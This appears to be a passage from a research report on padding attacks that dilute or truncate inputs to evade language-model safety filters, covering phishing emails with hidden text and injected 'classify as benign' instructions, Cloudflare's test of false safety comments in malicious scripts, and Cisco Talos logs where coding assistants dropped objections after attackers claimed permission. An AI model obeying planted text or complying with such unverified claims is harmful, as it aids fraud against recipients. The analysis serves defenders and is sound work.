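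In the worst case for a cascade, every input reaches the second stage. An operator who lacks the capacity for that can cap the number of second-stage checks and hold back suspicious inputs once the cap is reached. In the earlier example, this would hold back about 5% of harmless inputs, far fewer than if the whole service failed closed. Separate capacity for short messages would keep a flood of long documents from delaying everyone else.

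The operator should test these limits in advance by switching off the filter in a test system and checking what reaches the main model. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks even when the classifiers worked, and a timeout with the wrong default can do the same.

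## Padding seen in email and code screening

Researchers built nearly all the long attacks described so far. Most evidence that criminals use padding comes from companies that screen email for phishing (fraudulent messages that try to make the recipient open a link or give away a password). These companies' filters protect an inbox instead of a main model, but some use language models to read the messages, so padding can affect them in similar ways.

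Padding to evade filters is older than language models. Early statistical spam filters added up evidence from individual words. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied how spammers could offset suspicious words by adding innocent ones.

### Hidden text in phishing emails

On 5 May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described two phishing emails that carried hidden, harmless text. One was a fake cloud storage renewal notice containing the small print of a real Adidas newsletter. The other was a health insurance scam containing a passage from a romance novel. Formatting hid the extra text from the recipient, but a filter that processes an email's underlying code would include it. The attackers apparently hoped that the filter would classify the scam as an ordinary newsletter or story.

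Sublime's filter caught both emails. In the first, it detected signals that the extra text did not change, such as imitation of a known brand, suspicious links and a sender who had never written to the recipient.

The newsletter text and the passage that Sublime published from the second email are each only a few hundred words long, although IT Brew, a trade news site, describes the second email as containing a whole novel. Either text would fit easily in a modern language model's context window, so the padding was probably meant to change the filter's score rather than to push the scam out of the scanned window or use up a scanning budget.

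Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in the week of the interview. He also said, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine a situation where it would. His account is weaker evidence than a test with a known number of attacks, because a company learns about an email its filter missed only if a recipient or an analyst reports it.

The tactic predates 2026. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with a large amount of hidden text, including irrelevant comments in several languages and instructions for any language model to classify the email as benign. The security company StrongestLayer said the attack used prompt injection to bypass AI scanners, but that wording doesn't make clear whether it succeeded.

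### What the email counts measure

Other companies report much larger numbers. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reports that the email security company Barracuda identified more than one million phishing emails with added text, a tactic the industry calls text salting. The Russian security magazine Xakep, in *Спам-фильтры на основе ИИ можно обмануть с помощью старого трюка* (2026), adds that Barracuda had been finding the emails since April and that they imitated mailings from shops.

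A related trick uses invisible characters, rather than added harmless text, to break up the words in an email before a filter analyses them. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes the trick, and Techno-Science's *These invisible characters fool some anti-phishing filters* gives Microsoft's counts of it.

| Company | Period | What it counted | What happened |
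| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sublime | One week in 2026 | A few dozen unique cases of hidden harmless text | No known successes |
| Barracuda | April to July 2026 | More than 1 million phishing emails with added harmless words | Conventional defences mostly recognise the trick, while some AI tools proved vulnerable |
| Microsoft | From February 2026, with a sharp drop in mid-May | More than 1.3 million emails with invisible characters on the first day, and over 2.3 million on some later days | Other parts of its defences caught more than 99% |

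Sublime's few dozen cases and Barracuda's million emails are compatible. A phishing campaign can send one template to thousands of people, which Sublime might count as one unique case and Barracuda as thousands of emails. The two companies also have different customers.

Microsoft's figures show that a tactic can be very common and still rarely succeed, so the volume of padded email is poor evidence that padding works. If other defences caught more than 99% of 1.3 million emails, they missed fewer than 13,000 that day, and the check for invisible characters may have stopped some of those. Sending email costs so little that attackers may keep using a trick that rarely works.

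Sublime's other statements concern the mix of attacks. In a June follow-up, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) say that attempts to trick a security tool into a harmless verdict make up almost all the prompt injection the company sees. They also describe a campaign Sublime caught that used hidden text imitating data from a web browser. Bertiger and Wescott say that the kind of injection that makes headlines, such as "ignore previous instructions", accounts for less than 1%, but they don't say of what total. Neither figure measures the share of phishing emails that contain padding.

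Hidden text is easier to handle than the padding in a long document, because the filter can compare what the email contains with what the recipient sees. According to Xakep, conventional email defences remove hidden elements and treat a large amount of invisible text as suspicious. Many legitimate newsletters also hide a line or two, such as the inbox preview, so the amount of hidden text matters more than its presence. A system that discards hidden text before scanning must also keep it from any AI assistant that summarises the email.

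### Cloudflare's test of malicious scripts

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, has published a more detailed study of code. Its customers can run small programs called Workers on it, and Cloudflare uses language models to look for abusive ones. In March 2026, its threat research team found a script with thousands of lines of repetitive comments, which are notes for human readers that have no effect when the program runs. These were written in several languages to assure AI reviewers that the code was safe.

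Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes the test that followed. The team took 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, more than half for phishing and about a third for proxy services. It made 23 variants of each, with up to 1,000 false safety claims scattered through the code, and asked seven models whether each script was malicious. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but it calls three "frontier" and the other four, which are faster and cheaper, "non-frontier".

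File size was associated with much larger differences in detection than the claims were:

| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detection with no added claims | With 1 claim | With 20 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
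| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The models caught nearly all the scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB. With 54 scripts in the first group and 33 in the second, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. The two groups in between have only 13 scripts in total, too few to show clearly where detection starts to fall.

The team didn't assign sizes at random, so the large scripts may differ from the small ones in other ways. Many of the large ones contained libraries, which are packages of reusable code. A kind of abuse that needs a large library might also be harder to recognise, and Cloudflare doesn't break down the size groups by type of abuse. If several large scripts share the same library, they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated scripts would.

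A large library does not prove that the developer wanted to hide something, because some programs need one. The size results therefore measure how well models screen large malicious scripts, whether or not anyone padded them on purpose.

The published totals also don't fit seven models. One hundred scripts, 23 variants and seven models would make 16,100 calls, but Cloudflare reports 18,400, the number eight models would make. It reports 789 valid verdicts on the original scripts, more than the 700 that seven models would give. The team may have left an eighth model out of the results or run one model twice.

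### Unread code and diluted code

Cloudflare blames both truncation and dilution for the missed large scripts, but its design can't tell them apart for those over 3 MB.

The models' context windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so every model received a truncated version of every script over 3 MB. The model with the smallest window could read at most an eighth of a 3 MB script. The models could read between 6% and 44% of the largest script, which was 6.3 MB. Cloudflare doesn't report how often the malicious code was in the part the models received.

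The paper reports that models missed malicious code even with a 2.8 MB window, and that dilution can hide code that fits entirely within the window. But it gives no detection rate for large scripts that a model read in full, which is the figure that would support the claim about dilution.

The ten scripts between 1 and 3 MB could have helped show whether dilution or truncation caused the misses, because the smallest window was too short for all of them and the largest could probably hold most. If the model with the largest window had missed these scripts as often as the other models did, dilution would be a likely cause. If it had caught nearly all of them, truncation would be a likely cause. Cloudflare publishes only the average for each size group, so readers can't compare the models. A better test would add different amounts of harmless library code to the same malicious scripts and use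 only models that can read the longest version in full.

Cloudflare's models caught every script between 100 and 500 KB, while filters caught only 23% of the harmful inputs at SafetyNIAH's longest setting, roughly 200 KB of text. The models and tasks differ, but the harmful share of the text may also be larger in the scripts, since a phishing page can be malicious from start to finish. If that explains the gap, it fits the earlier evidence that dilution matters more than length alone.

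Cloudflare recommends separating a script's own code from library code and cutting the library code first when something has to be cut. An operator can recognise an unmodified library by comparing its cryptographic hash with that of the published version. A 3 MB script might then have only 20 KB left for the model to check. The match has to be exact, because an attacker could put malicious code inside an altered copy of a popular library.

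### How false safety claims affected detection

Adding 1,000 false claims to each script raised detection in five of the seven models. The biggest increase, from 65% to 91%, was in one of the cheaper models. Cloudflare attributes this to a "repetition alarm", in which the model treats the large number of assurances as a sign of fraud. Adding more text can therefore make an attacker easier to catch, just as repetitive padding is easier to detect when a filter measures repetition directly.

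The other two models became less accurate, one falling from 72% to 68% and the other from 90% to 72%. The second did even worse with only 20 claims, at 67%. Average detection across all seven models was 68% with no claims, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000, but an operator's result would depend heavily on the choice of model.

Cloudflare also concludes that false claims work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. Detection was 53.3% for those files, compared with 67.3% for the original scripts, and rose to almost 99% when comments made up more than half the file. File size could produce the same pattern. Twenty comments make up a smaller share of a longer script, so the under-1% group probably contains more of the large scripts, which the models tended to miss anyway.

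The size table shows how strong this effect could be. With no added claims, the models caught about 96% of scripts under 500 KB and 32% of larger ones. Even if the comments had no effect, a group of one-third small scripts and two-thirds large ones would have a detection rate of about 54%, which is almost exactly what Cloudflare measured. The 99% at the other end is close to the models' detection rate on small scripts without comments.

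The study included no harmless scripts, so it couldn't measure a false alarm rate. A model that labeled every script malicious would have scored 100%. Some of the increase at 1,000 claims might come from models flagging any heavily commented file, which would be a problem for developers who document their code thoroughly.

Two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer when a script contained 1,000 or more claims. Cloudflare excluded these responses from its comparison by comment share. In a live system, such a response would leave the script without a verdict.

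Real attackers have tried to cause such refusals with very little text. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found a malicious script containing a comment meant to trigger an AI system's safety rules and stop it from analyzing the script.

Cloudflare's simplest remedy for both tricks is to remove comments before the model reads the code. This removes no executable code, but the comments still need to be scanned if a coding agent will read the file.

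The team chose 100 scripts that Cloudflare's production blocking rules had already confirmed as abusive, so the sample includes none that got past every control. Because other controls had caught these scripts, the low detection rates don't mean that large malicious scripts usually get past Cloudflare.

### What attackers ask AI assistants

*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026), from the security research group Cisco Talos, examines what attackers typed into coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, using logs from the attackers' own computers. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or techniques for tricking the models. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied.

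In one case, an assistant objected to a bulk email scheme because the recipients had never signed up, but dropped its objection when the operator claimed they were his former users. Other models asked for proof of authorisation or refused to run an exploit against a live website. One attacker who met resistance switched to a model without safety training.

An attacker who can succeed with one sentence has little reason to prepare a long input. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some attackers started a new session partway through a task to avoid restrictions. Unlike padding, this gives the model less text to consider. Talos also describes a toolkit that divided an operation among more than a dozen agents so that no single request revealed the whole plan. This resembles an attack spread across several windows, but the pieces are in separate requests,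 so a filter that scans each request in full would still process only one piece at a time.

The logs are probably not a representative sample. According to Axios, Talos found them because the attackers accidentally exposed them online, so careful attackers are likely to be underrepresented. Talos calls the collection "significant" but doesn't say how many logs or attackers it covers. Talos also doesn't say whether it looked for padding.

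Unlike the phishers, the attackers in the logs wanted an assistant's help and could argue with it, rephrase a request or try another model. A phisher has to get a finished message past someone else's filter and usually can't respond to its decision. Padding may therefore be more useful in email than in a conversation, and its apparent absence from Talos's logs is weak evidence of how often it appears in documents or web pages.

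Some sessions were long without any padding. In one operation, two sessions contained more than 4,200 actions by the assistant. Martin and Roger's finding that classifiers miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts could apply to sessions like these, but Talos didn't test whether length affected the models' refusals.

### Measuring how common padding is

Barracuda's count shows that attackers use padding in email on a large scale. We can't calculate a rate from it because Barracuda didn't publish how many phishing emails it caught in the same period. None of these sources records a padded attack on a safety filter in front of a main model, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

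Success rates also need a baseline, because a padded email that reaches an inbox might have done so without the padding. An email company could measure this by scoring each padded message twice, once as the attacker sent it and once with the hidden text removed. If its filter flagged 95 of 100 cleaned messages but only 80 of the originals, the padding would have lowered detection by 15 percentage points.

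The sample would have to include messages that the filter missed and recipients reported, because testing only caught emails would make padding look less effective than it is. The company could also run ordinary newsletters through the same comparison to see whether removing hidden text changes the false alarm rate.
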